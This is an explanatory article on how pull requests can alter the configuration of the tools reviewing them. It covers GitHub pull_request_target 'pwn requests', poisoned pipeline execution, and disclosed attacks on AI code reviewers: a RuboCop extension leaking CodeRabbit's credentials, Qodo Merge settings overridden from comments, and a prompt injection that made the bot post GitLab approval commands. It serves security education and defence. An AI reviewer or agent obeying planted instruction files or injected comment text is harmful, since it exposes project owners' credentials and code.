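# Repository configuration as an attack channel: pull requests that change the tools reviewing them

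## How a pull request is reviewed, and which files steer the review

A pull request (called a merge request on GitLab) is a proposal to merge file changes into a software project, which others can review before it is accepted. People read the changes, and programs check them too: test suites, linters that look for style errors and common mistakes, scanners that look for security flaws, and AI models that write review comments. Many of these programs read their settings from files that are usually stored in the project beside the code, so one pull request can change both the code and the settings of the program that checks it. This can weaken the check if the program uses the proposed settings instead of the ones the project has already accepted.

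### From proposal to merge

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Each recorded change is a commit. A branch is a parallel version of the files, and most projects treat one branch, often named main, as the accepted version. Adding commits directly to the repository requires write access. On GitHub, the most widely used code host, someone without write access can make a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, and change the copy freely.

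In an invented example, a small online shop publishes its software in a public repository of 400 source files. Mira, a programmer with no write access, wants to add a function that exports orders. She forks the repository, creates a branch in her fork, writes one new file and commits it. Then she opens a pull request. The branch she wants to merge into is called the base branch, and her proposed version of the files is called the head.

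GitHub's *Pull requests* calls this arrangement the fork and pull model, and notes that people can push changes to a fork they created without the original project's permission. Every GitHub user can read every public repository, so the author of a head may be a stranger to the project's maintainers. Small teams working on private code more often share one repository and open pull requests from branches inside it. The authors of these pull requests already have write access, though the project may still require a colleague's approval before a merge.

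Mira's pull request now has its own page, which shows a diff, the line-by-line difference between her files and the existing ones. Reviewers can comment on any line. Meanwhile, continuous integration (CI) starts, which automatically builds, tests and scans each proposed change. GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, takes its instructions from workflows, which are files in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory. According to GitHub, an event such as opening a pull request triggers a workflow, which contains one or more jobs. Each job is a series of steps, and each step runs a script or a ready-made component. The steps run on a server called a runner. On runners that GitHub provides, every run gets a fresh virtual machine.

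An early step in most workflows copies the project's files onto the runner. Someone must have chosen which version to copy: the base branch, the head, or a simulated merge of the two, which GitHub prepares so that tools can evaluate the result without changing the base branch. The head and the simulated merge both contain Mira's edits, so a tool that reads its settings from either one reads whatever she wrote.

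Some steps need credentials, such as a password for a private package registry or an API key for an AI model. The project stores these credentials with the code host as secrets, and the CI system passes them to workflows that reference them. GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered from a fork, except for a token named `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which lets the workflow act on the repository. The extent of this protection depends on which event started the workflow.

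Each check then reports a pass or a failure on the pull request. An administrator can require certain checks, and collaborators then cannot merge into the protected branch until those checks pass. A panel near the end of the page, which GitHub's *About pull requests* calls the merge box, lists the requirements not yet met. Suppose Mira's tests pass, the scanner reports nothing, and a maintainer approves and merges her pull request. All her changes then become part of the base branch, including her new file and any edits to settings files.

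### Three kinds of review configuration

Review configuration means any file in the repository that changes what a review tool checks, ignores, runs or reports. The definition is based on effect because the files take very different forms, including program code, lists of paths and plain English.

CI workflows and the scripts they call are one kind of file that steers the review. They include the files in `.github/workflows`, as well as a `Makefile` and a JavaScript project's `package.json`, both of which can define build and test commands. A workflow step may simply run a test command defined in the `Makefile`, so a pull request's author can change what CI does without editing the workflow.

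Settings files for linters and scanners are a second kind of file that steers the review. According to *Configuration Files* by ESLint, a linter for JavaScript, a project can use `eslint.config.js` to set which rules apply and how strictly, which files to skip, and which plugins to load. The file is itself a JavaScript program. Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for patterns associated with flaws, has a simpler file, `.semgrepignore`, which lists paths. According to Semgrep, the tool generates no findings for files on that list, although its separate scan for leaked credentials ignores `.semgrepignore`. GitHub's own scanner for leaked credentials has an equivalent file, `.github/secret_scanning.yml`, and GitHub automatically closes alerts for the paths a project lists there.

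Exclusions can also be written in the code under review. If a programmer adds a `nosemgrep` comment next to a line, Semgrep records the finding but marks it as ignored. ESLint accepts similar comments, and its configuration file has an option that disables them. Because these comments are submitted with the code they apply to, a tool has no older version of them to consult. The only protection is a setting elsewhere that limits what the comments can do.

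The newest kind consists of instruction and permission files for AI coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files and execute commands, and acting on the results. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) separate files that toggle an agent's settings, such as which actions it may take without asking, from files that guide its behaviour in prose, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, takes permissions from `.claude/settings.json`, which can also define hooks (scripts that run at set points in the agent's work). GitLab has a file specifically for review, `.gitlab/duo/mr-review-instructions.yaml`, which shapes the comments that its AI reviewer, Duo, posts on merge requests.

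The prose files can do harm even though they contain only text. The AGENTS.md project describes its format as a README for agents and says that an agent will attempt to run any test commands listed in the file. Agents also give the `AGENTS.md` nearest to the file they are editing precedence over those higher up. A pull request's author can therefore change an agent's instructions for part of a project by adding an `AGENTS.md` in a subdirectory, without changing the main one.

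### How common agent instruction files are

The best count comes from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of public GitHub repositories as of October 16, 2026. It covers 22,854 repositories in thirteen programming languages, all with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's bookmark, a rough measure of popularity) and some activity in the preceding 90 days. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an `AGENTS.md` or a `CLAUDE.md` in their top directory. The share was 23.2% in the lowest tier of stars and 59.6% among the 89 most-starred repositories. It was 40.8% for TypeScript projects and 13.0% for C projects.

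Zarzycki found 2,388 repositories with both `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, 2,566 with only `AGENTS.md` and 1,052 with only `CLAUDE.md`. In most of the repositories with both, one file points to the other, so an edit to a single file changes the instructions for several vendors' agents. 29.1% of repositories have at least one of the formats on Zarzycki's list, which also includes others such as GitHub Copilot's `.github/copilot-instructions.md`.

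These figures count files and do not measure how many of the projects have an agent reviewing pull requests, which is when a changed instruction file affects a verdict. Zarzycki makes no claim about use. The census also omits instruction files in subdirectories and all less popular repositories. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower popularity threshold and found configuration for AI coding tools in 2,853 of 32,564 repositories, about 9%. The two studies differ in both date and selection, so the gap between 9% and 26% does not measure growth.

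Galster and colleagues also looked at which mechanisms projects use. The mechanism affects how much damage a changed file could do. Most projects that configure an agent have given it prose files to read, and far fewer have committed files that grant permissions or start scripts. Settings files were common among projects set up for Google's Gemini tools (62.3%), but settings and hooks each appeared in fewer than 20% of the 1,297 repositories with Claude Code configuration.

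### Sound and self-referential review

Let *c* be the review configuration on the base branch, and let *c′* be the configuration after the change. Write *R*(configuration, change) for the verdict that a tool returns on a change under a given configuration, such as a count of findings, a pass or failure, or a set of comments. A sound review computes *R*(*c*, change), whereas a self-referential review computes *R*(*c′*, change), so the change helps determine how the tool judges it.

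When a pull request doesn't change the configuration, *c′* equals *c* and the two reviews match. Most pull requests are probably like this, so a project could run a self-referential setup for years without seeing any difference.

Now suppose Mira's export function is flawed because it builds a database query from unchecked user input. Her pull request also adds one line to the scanner's exclusion list, which was empty before, naming the new file. The scanner found nothing in the existing 400 files, and the project requires the scan to finish with no findings.

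| | *R*(*c*, change) | *R*(*c′*, change) |
|---|---|---|
| Source files after the change | 401 | 401 |
| Files on the exclusion list | 0 | 1 |
| Files scanned | 401 | 400 |
| Findings | 1 | 0 |
| Required check | fails | passes |

The code and the scanner are the same in both columns. On the pull request page, the pass in the right-hand column looks identical to the pass a flawless file would get. An attentive maintainer could still catch the extra line in the diff, but would then be doing the check that the scanner was meant to do.

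Mira may have added the line in good faith. Projects often exclude generated code and test data from scanning, and she might believe that her file belongs with them. Under *R*(*c*, change), the maintainer sees the one finding next to the proposed exclusion and can decide whether the exclusion is justified. Under *R*(*c′*, change), the exclusion takes effect before anybody has agreed to it. Base-branch configuration prevents this by reading review configuration from the base branch and never from the head, so the review uses *c*. It doesn't prevent a maintainer from approving a bad exclusion. After the merge, *c′* becomes the new *c*, and every later review skips the file as configured.

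The single letter *c* is a simplification, because a project has several review tools with several settings files. A CI run may take the workflow from the base branch while the linter it starts reads its rules from the head. Such a review is partly sound and partly self-referential, so whether a tool reads trusted configuration often has no yes-or-no answer. An AI reviewer can also produce different comments on the same input. *R* is then a distribution of verdicts, and changing an instruction file shifts that distribution.

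### Two harms

A weaker verdict, as in Mira's case, is one of the two harms that self-referential review can cause. The tool works as designed but reports less than it should have. This does harm only if the maintainer merges the pull request, because otherwise the flawed file never reaches the base branch.

The other harm is code that runs with the reviewer's credentials. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a guide to one of the events that can trigger a workflow, explains that the danger comes when a workflow that holds the repository's secrets runs something from a stranger's files, not when it only copies them onto a runner. The guide lists build scripts, test commands, dependencies and configuration files among the possible carriers of hostile code. Whatever runs has access to the workflow's secrets and token. This harm can occur whatever the reviewer's verdict, and even if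 the pull request is never merged. A maintainer who closes the pull request an hour later still has to revoke any stolen key.

The two harms need separate remedies. Reading the exclusion list from the base branch restores Mira's missing finding, but it doesn't make a test suite safe, because tests have to execute the proposed code. Keeping secrets out of the test run protects the project in that case, although a run without secrets can still produce a false pass.

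An edit to one file can both weaken the review and make the reviewing tool take other actions. An edited `eslint.config.js` can switch off a rule, and because ESLint executes the file to read its settings, the same edit can run other code on the machine. An instruction file can make an AI reviewer more lenient, and if the reviewer has a command line and a token, the instructions may also lead it to use them. The severity depends on what the tool can access, which can't be determined from the settings file alone.

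### Why the configuration stays in the repository

Keeping every setting where a pull request cannot change it would be an obvious defence, and some products allow this. Semgrep lets an organisation define exclusions on its web platform, for one project or for all of them, and Galster and colleagues note that projects configure some of Copilot's settings through GitHub's website. Maintainers still commit review configuration alongside the code, for decent reasons.

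Keeping configuration in the repository records its changes and shares it with everyone who works on the project. Semgrep warns that creating a `.semgrepignore` lets developers edit it, but also advises projects to track the file in Git so that they have a log of changes and apply the exclusions consistently. Anthropic recommends committing `.claude/settings.json` so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. Some of those entries take effect only after the person has marked the folder as trusted, and a few never take effect from a repository file.

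The last reason is that people can try out a setting before they adopt it, which conflicts directly with sound review. On an ordinary pull request, GitHub runs the workflow file from the simulated merge, so a maintainer who repairs a broken workflow sees the repaired version run before merging it. This is a deliberate use of *R*(*c′*, change). A system that only computed *R*(*c*, change) would test every new workflow under the old one, and the maintainer wouldn't learn of a mistake until after the merge. For pull requests from forks, GitHub limits the risk by giving these runs a read-only token and no other secrets. This addresses credential theft but doesn't settle whether the verdict can be trusted.

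Forbidding edits to these files would not be practical either. Zarzycki found that projects had edited 81.8% of agent instruction sets after creating them, so pull requests that touch them are routine. Projects must therefore decide who may change which file. The GitLab issue *Allow use of .semgrepignore file in Semgrep-based SAST analyzer* discusses whether GitLab's scanner should obey an exclusion list in the repository. It lists as a drawback that people who cannot edit the project's CI variables, where exclusions are otherwise set, could edit that file.

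GitLab keeps all of its own AI instruction files in the repository. Every change under the `.ai/` directory needs a dedicated review, including approval from a person responsible for the agents' setup, because a mistake in these files affects every contributor's sessions at once.

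## CI workflows on GitHub: two triggers and two versions of the rules

A CI workflow usually starts the project's other checks, so a pull request author who can change the workflow can change or remove all of them at once. On GitHub, the workflow file specifies the event that starts it, and this event determines which version of the file GitHub runs. For a pull request, the event can be `pull_request`, where GitHub runs the workflow as the pull request would leave it, or `pull_request_target`, where GitHub runs a version that the project has already accepted and gives it the project's secrets.

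### What happens on each trigger

Suppose the shop's workflow runs on `pull_request`, and Mira opens her pull request from her fork. GitHub reads the workflow file from the simulated merge, so any edits she has made to it take effect. The run gets only the read-only token that GitHub allows forks. Workflows usually copy the files onto the runner with `actions/checkout`, which also uses the simulated merge unless the workflow specifies another version. A maintainer may also have to approve the run first, because GitHub restricts runs from forks to stop strangers from using the runners as free computing power.

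If the workflow names `pull_request_target`, GitHub reads the workflow file from the default branch, the one the project has chosen as its main version. `actions/checkout` also copies the default branch unless the workflow specifies otherwise. By default, none of Mira's files reach the runner, so GitHub considers it safe to provide secrets and a token that can write to the repository. The trigger suits chores such as labelling a new pull request, where the workflow needs write access but doesn't need to run the contributor's code.

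GitHub withholds secrets from `pull_request` runs only when the pull request comes from a fork, so there are three cases to compare.

| | `pull_request`, from a fork | `pull_request`, from a branch in the same repository | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | simulated merge | simulated merge | default branch |
| Files copied by default | simulated merge | simulated merge | default branch |
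| Can the author edit the workflow that runs? | yes | yes | no |
| Token | read-only | can have write access | usually has write access |
| Other secrets | none | available | available |
| Who can open the pull request | anyone | people with write access | anyone |

When a stranger opens a pull request, `pull_request` protects the credentials but lets the author rewrite the check. With `pull_request_target`, the author can't change the check, but a mistake can expose the credentials. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, a guide for contributors to the Hadoop project, calls `pull_request_target` a trap for the many users who expected a more secure version of `pull_request`.

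### How a trusted workflow comes to run untrusted code

The mistake often begins with a reasonable need. Suppose the shop's tests use a package from a private registry. A `pull_request` run from a fork has no password for that registry, so the tests fail for every outside contributor. A maintainer switches the trigger to `pull_request_target`, which supplies the password, and the tests pass. But they now test the default branch instead of the contribution, so they pass for every pull request. The maintainer notices this and sets `actions/checkout` to copy the pull request's head. The tests now run on the contribution, but anyone with a GitHub account can run commands with the shop's credentials.

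This is a pwn request. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, written for the Python Software Foundation, Fiedler and Larson (2026) describe the unsafe version of such a workflow as one line away from the safe one. They don't consider the maintainers of the affected projects careless.

The harm occurs when the next step runs something from the head. GitHub's example is `make test`. The workflow file comes from the default branch and still contains that command, but `make` reads the definition of `test` from the `Makefile`, which now comes from the head. Whoever opened the pull request can therefore change what the command does, even though the maintainers reviewed the command itself.

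The same applies to anything else a step loads. Installing a project's packages can run scripts that the project or its dependencies define. Even linting the head can run the author's code, since ESLint's configuration file is a program. GitHub's condition for using `pull_request_target` with a stranger's files is that the workflow only inspects them as data, for example by checking the length of each file name. By default, `actions/checkout` puts the files in the directory where later commands run. Choosing a separate directory makes it less likely that a command will load them by accident, but it doesn't help if a tool then loads settings from that directory.

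Maintainers can often avoid the problem by splitting the work into two workflows. A `pull_request` workflow runs the contributor's code without secrets and saves its results as an artifact, a file that other runs can download. A separate workflow then starts on `workflow_run`, an event that fires when another workflow starts or finishes. This second workflow has secrets and write access even if the first had neither, so it can post the results as a comment. The contributor's code can write anything to the artifact, and GitHub warns that the privileged workflow must treat it as untrusted data. The split also doesn't help with tests that need the private package to run. GitHub accepts that some jobs, such as coverage reports that depend on a private registry, need a fork's code and elevated trust together.

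### Direct and indirect poisoned pipeline execution

Pwn requests belong to a wider class of attack that is not specific to GitHub. The attacker can propose or commit changes to a repository but has no access to the build machine, and uses files in the repository to run commands on it. Cider Security, a build-security company, named this class poisoned pipeline execution in its 2022 list of the top ten risks in CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, adopted the list and catalogues this entry as CICD-SEC-4.

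In direct poisoned pipeline execution, the attacker changes the file that defines the pipeline, which on GitHub is the workflow file. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves that file alone and changes something it uses, such as a `Makefile`, a test script or a tool's settings.

`pull_request_target` prevents the direct form, because the pull request cannot change which workflow file runs. The indirect form is still possible if any step executes something from the head, and attackers exploited workflows with this weakness in awesome-go and Trivy in early 2026. A `pull_request` workflow is open to both forms, but a run from a fork has no secrets worth stealing. Some projects require an extra approval for changes under `.github/workflows`, which helps against the direct form but not against an edited `Makefile`.

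A privileged run can cause damage without revealing any secrets, because different workflows share a cache. The cache stores downloaded packages and build results for later runs to reuse. If an attacker can write to it, a later, more trusted run may use the altered files. Fiedler and Larson describe such an attack in December 2024 on Ultralytics, which publishes computer-vision software. Attackers compromised the project's workflows and poisoned its build cache, which put malicious releases on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The security engineer William Woodruff traced the entry point to a `pull_request_target` workflow.

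GitHub now lets these workflows restore entries from the default branch's cache but not create or overwrite them. A project can opt out of this limit, which brings the risk back. Projects that use their own machines as runners face a further risk because these machines, unlike GitHub's fresh virtual machines, may keep files from one run to the next or have access to an internal network.

### What a passing check proves

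Suppose the shop's administrators require a check called `tests` before anyone can merge. GitHub recognises this check by its name, which is the name of the job rather than the workflow that contains it, as a reply in the forum thread *Github Actions as Required Status Checks* explains.

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check can be either a check, such as the result of a GitHub Actions job, or a commit status, which is a mark that an outside service attaches to a commit. A successful, skipped or neutral result meets the requirement. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* says that a required check must have succeeded in the repository within the past seven days, and that if a check and a commit status share a name, both must pass. None of these rules depends on whether the job's steps have changed.

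Under `pull_request`, Mira's pull request could make the `tests` job run only half the tests, or make GitHub skip the job, and still meet the requirement. The lack of secrets doesn't prevent this, because GitHub itself records how the job ended. A pass means only that a job named `tests` ended without failing on this version of the files. To learn what the job did, a maintainer has to read the workflow and everything it calls.

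Administrators can also specify where a check must come from. In 2021, GitHub's *About branch protection rules* warned that GitHub did not verify whether the author of a check had the right to use its name, and advised people to look at who had set each status before merging. In December of that year, GitHub's *Ensure required status checks provided by the intended app* (2021) announced that administrators could tie a required check to one GitHub App, a program registered to act on repositories. If another app or a user reports the result, GitHub blocks the merge and displays an error. New requirements default to the app that most recently reported the check. Existing requirements continued to accept any app until someone changed them, so an older project may still have the looser setting.

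Requiring the `tests` check to come from GitHub Actions prevents another program from reporting a false pass. This requirement doesn't protect against a rewritten job, because every GitHub Actions job in a repository reports through the same app, no matter who wrote its steps.

A stronger solution is to take the job from a version that the author cannot edit. GitHub lists authenticated status checks among the uses of `pull_request_target`, and organisations can require workflows kept outside the repository. GitHub's *Requiring workflows with rulesets now supports the pull_request_target trigger* (2023) announced that these required workflows can use that trigger too. With either approach, the author cannot change the list of steps, but the result may still depend on the author's files. If a step runs the test suite from the pull request's head, the author also supplies the tests and can get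 a pass by deleting a failing one. A scanner reads code without executing it, so a trusted workflow file can give a trustworthy result provided that the exclusion list also comes from the accepted version.

### When the author can push to the repository

If the shop gives Mira write access, she can push a branch to the shop's own repository and open a pull request from there. GitHub still takes the `pull_request` workflow from the simulated merge, including any edits she has made, but no longer withholds the secrets as it did when she worked from her fork. Her edited workflow can now use the shop's credentials. She doesn't need a pull request for this, since a workflow triggered by a push runs in the context of the pushed branch, usually with a token that has write access.

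GitHub's design relies on people with write access being trustworthy. That is reasonable for most small teams, but it fails when someone steals a collaborator's account.

Any person or integration with write permission can also set the state of any status check, according to the edition of GitHub's *About protected branches* for the self-hosted Enterprise Server. If the shop accepts `tests` from any source, Mira could mark it as passed without running anything. If the shop accepts it only from GitHub Actions, she would have to edit the job instead, and the edit would show in the diff. If the real `tests` job has already failed, a passing status with the same name doesn't cancel the failure, because both must pass.

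Some protections remain effective against an author with write access. One is to keep valuable secrets in a GitHub environment, a named set of secrets with its own conditions for use. The shop could create one for publishing releases and allow only the main branch to use it. GitHub used to test that condition against the head branch of a pull request, whose name the author chooses. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from December 8, 2025, GitHub would test the reference under which the workflow runs. A `pull_request` run now counts as a simulated merge, so it doesn't match a rule for the main branch. But a `pull_request_target` run counts as the default branch and does match, so an environment limited to that branch gives no protection against a pwn request.

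GitHub has also begun to separate permission to write code from permission to run workflows. By default, everyone with write access has both. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes actor rules, which list the people, roles and apps that may start a workflow, so an administrator can let a contributor push code but not start CI. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that a rule can also cover a single workflow file, so a team could restrict its deployment workflow to a few people and let everyone run the tests.

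### GitHub's changes to the defaults, 2025 and 2026

The December 2025 update also changed where `pull_request_target` workflows come from. Before then, GitHub took the workflow from the pull request's base branch, which the pull request's author chooses. If the shop had repaired a dangerous workflow on the main branch but still had the old file on a branch for an earlier release, a stranger could open a pull request against the old branch, and GitHub would run the unrepaired workflow with the shop's secrets. GitHub acknowledges that attackers exploited outdated workflows this way after maintainers believed they had fixed them.

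Since December 8, 2025, GitHub has taken `pull_request_target` workflows from the default branch, whichever base branch the pull request's author picks. Maintainers can therefore fix such a workflow once, without updating every old branch. The flaw also shows a weakness in relying on base-branch configuration as a general defence. The shop had accepted the files on both branches at some point, but the pull request's author could choose which branch supplied the rules.

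The change didn't affect workflows on the default branch that copy and run the head. In a March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) proposed policies that would let an organisation prohibit `pull_request_target` and allow only `pull_request`. The next change to reach users, version 7 of `actions/checkout`, was narrower. Released on June 18, 2026, it refuses to copy the head or the simulated merge of a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` workflow. It also refuses in a `workflow_run` workflow if a pull request event started the earlier run. The step fails, so the job normally stops before it can execute any of the fork's code.

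A maintainer who needs the old behaviour can add an input named `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` to the step. GitHub chose the name so that reviewers and scanning tools would notice it. A stranger can't add the input through a pull request, because both triggers use the workflow file from the default branch.

GitHub scheduled the same refusal for all supported older versions of `actions/checkout` on July 16. Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, describes the new default as already in effect. Projects received it automatically if their workflows refer to a major version of the component, such as version 4, but not if they refer to one exact version or commit. Security guides often recommend exact commits because they protect a project if someone tampers with a component, so some of the more careful projects have to install the new default themselves.

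The broadest change is a default block on `pull_request_target`. It relies on the workflow execution protections that GitHub previewed on June 18 and made generally available on September 17. These protections include actor rules and event rules; the event rules determine which events may start a workflow. Administrators set both in GitHub's settings pages, so a pull request cannot alter them by editing a file. GitHub adds a default event rule to affected public repositories. The rule first ran in evaluate mode, in which GitHub records the runs the rule would have blocked but lets them continue.

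GitHub originally planned to enforce the rule from November 2, 2026. That day, GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) postponed permanent enforcement to December 2 and announced two-hour trials on November 9 and 16. During the trials, blocked workflows would produce failed runs with an error message, so that maintainers could find out what depended on the trigger. The announcement doesn't confirm that GitHub carried out this plan, and GitHub had already postponed the block once, so as of December 5, enforcement is best treated as scheduled but unconfirmed. Maintainers can check their own repositories in the policy insights, where GitHub shows how it applies each rule.

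The block has several exemptions:

- Private and internal repositories are outside its scope, as is GitHub Enterprise Server.
- A public repository that already has an applicable event policy keeps that policy, and GitHub doesn't add the default rule.
- Administrators can explicitly allow `pull_request_target`, either generally or for particular workflow files.

Exempting one file lets a project keep a labelling workflow without allowing the trigger for every other workflow. The file's safety then depends on future edits, because the event rule will still allow the workflow if a maintainer later adds a step that fetches and runs code from the pull request's head.

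### What the new defaults leave open

GitHub says its change to `actions/checkout` covers only the most common way of fetching a fork's code. A workflow can still download the same files with `git` or GitHub's command-line tool, or take them from an artifact that a fork's run produced. It can also use `actions/checkout` to copy a stranger's unrelated repository. If a privileged workflow then runs any of this code, the risk is the same as before. The change also doesn't cover pull requests from branches in the same repository.

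The default block stops one event, whatever commands the workflow uses, so it closes some of the gaps that the `actions/checkout` change leaves, but only in repositories where it applies. Other events can also start a workflow with access to secrets. The most exposed is probably `issue_comment`, which fires when anyone comments on an issue or a pull request. Many projects use it for a bot that runs the tests when someone types a command in a comment. If the bot fetches the pull request's head and runs it, it creates a pwn request that neither the new `actions/checkout` nor the default block prevents.

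A comment can also do harm without any file from the head. Fiedler and Larson describe an April 2026 attack on elementary-data, a Python package whose repository had a workflow that inserted the text of comments into a shell script. The attacker posted a single comment on a pull request, and the workflow ran its text as commands, with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to commit a malicious file and push a release tag, and the project's release process then published the result on PyPI. Trusted configuration would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in a workflow the maintainers had already accepted.

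Fiedler and Larson therefore recommend going beyond GitHub's default and turning off dangerous triggers across a whole organisation. On GitHub's paid Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can do this with one policy, while on the free plan each repository needs its own. They advise administrators to check what the policy would block before enforcing it. When they published their advice on November 18, Fiedler had already set up the policy for the organisation that maintains PyPI. Larson was still moving the last few repositories in the organisation that develops Python off the insecure triggers, which had to happen before the policy could take effect there.

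## CodeRabbit and Qodo Merge: linter and reviewer settings that ran code or exposed credentials

A GitHub Actions workflow usually holds the secrets of one project. Many projects also send their pull requests to an outside company, whose AI reviewer runs on the company's servers with credentials for all its customers. If a pull request can run code on those servers, an attacker no longer has to find a project with an insecure workflow. Nils Amiet, a researcher at the security company Kudelski Security, demonstrated attacks on two such reviewers, CodeRabbit and Qodo Merge, that both began with a setting.

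### How a RuboCop setting ran code at CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is a review service that customers install as a GitHub app. When someone opens or updates a pull request, the service analyses the changes and posts its review as a comment. It uses language models and dozens of conventional linters and scanners, including RuboCop, which checks Ruby code. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) explains that the service looked for a `.rubocop.yml` file anywhere in the repository and passed it to RuboCop.

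Besides switching rules on and off, that file can tell RuboCop where to find the custom checks that teams often write. According to RuboCop's *Extensions*, a project can list Ruby files in its settings, and RuboCop passes the paths directly to Ruby's own function for loading code. This documented behavior lets whoever writes the settings file choose a program for RuboCop to run, because loading a Ruby file executes the statements in it.

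Amiet signed up for a free trial, connected a private test repository and opened a pull request with a settings file and an extension. RuboCop loaded the extension on one of CodeRabbit's production servers, and the extension sent Amiet the server's environment variables. These are named values that a program receives when it starts, and companies often use them to supply credentials.

### From one server to a million repositories

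The variables included API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, a GitLab access token, and a database's address and password. An attacker could have run up bills with the API keys and tried to read or destroy data in the database. The most dangerous item was the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

Each customer who installs a GitHub app chooses which repositories it may access. The company behind the app proves its identity to GitHub with a single private key, and can then request a short-lived token for any customer's installation. Anyone else who has the key can do the same, and can keep requesting new tokens for as long as the key remains valid.

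Customers had given CodeRabbit's app write access to their files, issues and pull requests. With the key, an attacker could have copied private code, rewritten a project's history or replaced the downloadable files in a release with malware. A reviewer that only comments needs just read access to the files, and with that access an attacker could have copied private code but not changed the code or its releases.

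The app couldn't edit workflow files, but an attacker with the app's key could have edited a build script that a workflow calls, which is indirect poisoned pipeline execution. The app also had write access to commit statuses, so in a project that accepts a required check from any source, an attacker could have reported a false pass with the key alone.

The figure of a million repositories is the number CodeRabbit's website advertised as under review. Amiet notes that it probably includes projects on GitLab and other hosts, which the GitHub key wouldn't open. He counted more than 80,000 installations of the GitHub app, each covering at least one repository and perhaps all of an organisation's code, so the key's reach was very large, though its exact extent is unknown.

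### A correct warning that stopped nothing

While the extension was running, CodeRabbit's AI reviewer commented on the same pull request, warning of a critical security risk. Amiet attributes the failure to missing context, as the application flagged the dangerous code without linking it to what was happening on its own server.

Better recognition of the attack would not have helped much, because a review comment only advises the people who run the repository on whether to merge. Here the attacker ran the repository, and the attack needed no merge. CodeRabbit could have made its linters wait for the model's approval, but a single missed attack would still have exposed every credential on the server. Amiet had also not tried to disguise the extension, so the model's correct warning is weak evidence that it would catch a concealed one. Isolation limits the damage whether or not anyone recognises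 the attack.

### What CodeRabbit changed

Amiet reported the flaw on January 24, 2025, and CodeRabbit acknowledged it the same day. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), staff disabled RuboCop within an hour and replaced the relevant credentials within three. Within twelve hours they had moved RuboCop into the company's sandbox, which restricts what a program can access. CodeRabbit confirmed the fix to Kudelski on January 30, and both companies published their accounts on August 19.

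CodeRabbit already used sandboxes as standard and called running RuboCop outside one an oversight. An audit found no other service outside the sandbox, and the company added automated checks to prevent such deployments. Its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, but the company wrote in its statement's subheading that nobody had. The more cautious wording is better because Amiet had queried a couple of installations with the leaked key to confirm that it worked.

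The company understood the danger in principle. The article *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs* (Giannini and Gill, 2025), which CodeRabbit's chief executive co-wrote in April, described ESLint and RuboCop plugins as untrusted code that needs a sandbox. It appeared after the fix but before the flaw became public.

The article also shows why the location of a sandbox's boundary matters. CodeRabbit runs on Cloud Run, a Google service that puts two layers of isolation around each server instance. Inside the instance, CodeRabbit adds a jail around individual processes. The variables that Amiet captured include Cloud Run settings, so RuboCop was probably inside Google's layers but outside CodeRabbit's jail. Google's layers could not protect the credentials from RuboCop because the credentials were in the same instance.

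### Qodo Merge: settings in a comment

Qodo Merge, also known as PR-Agent, is an open-source AI reviewer that projects can run in their own workflows. Users give it commands in pull request comments. A comment could also include options that overwrote the tool's settings, and *Careful Where You Code* (Amiet, 2024) showed that these settings included the addresses of the services it connects to. A commenter could substitute their own machine's address, and the tool would send its access token or API key there. The attacker didn't have to run code, change a file or, on a public project, be a member.

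A stolen token's permissions determined what an attacker could do with it. An example workflow in the tool's documentation gave the token write access to the repository's files. GitHub cancels such a token when the job ends, so an attacker has to use it immediately, which a small program can do. Amiet built a test repository modelled on one public project and used the token to change a build script and start the build. The altered build captured the credentials for publishing the project's software on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged applications.

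The same report described a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as instructions. GitLab runs certain short commands when they appear in comments. A commenter could manipulate the model's answer so that Qodo Merge posted one of these commands, and GitLab would run it with the tool's permissions. An outsider could approve a merge request this way but not merge it, because merging needs an extra value that the tool never sends.

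Amiet presented the flaws in December 2024 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to the congress programme, there were several attempts to report them, but Qodo had no security contact. Qodo later acknowledged a communication gap and set one up. On a public project, the ability to comment was enough to exploit the flaws, though Qodo argued that an attacker needed specific access to the repository. It also said the flaws didn't affect enterprise customers, but added in the same statement that those customers' own staff could have carried out prompt injections.

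Qodo tried to fix the settings flaw by banning certain setting names from comments. This blocked the original attack, but comments could still change every other setting. Qodo Merge manages its settings with Dynaconf, a Python library. If a value starts with certain markers, Dynaconf evaluates the rest as a template and stores the result. Amiet (2026), in *How We Exploited Qodo*, describes using such a template to produce a forbidden setting under a permitted name. Qodo then banned one more name, but Amiet bypassed that too, with a template that changed the settings while Dynaconf was evaluating it.

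The list failed because it checked setting names, while Dynaconf also acted on their values. Qodo eventually removed the cause by turning off template evaluation. Dynaconf had no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue until March 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33154* (2026) describes how the library could run commands if an attacker influenced its settings, because it evaluated template expressions without a sandbox.

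### Qodo Merge Pro: settings in a file

Qodo also sells a hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, which had more than 15,000 installations when Amiet wrote about it. In the attack on this version, the hostile setting came from `.pr_agent.toml`, a file at the root of a repository, and a comment only triggered the last step.

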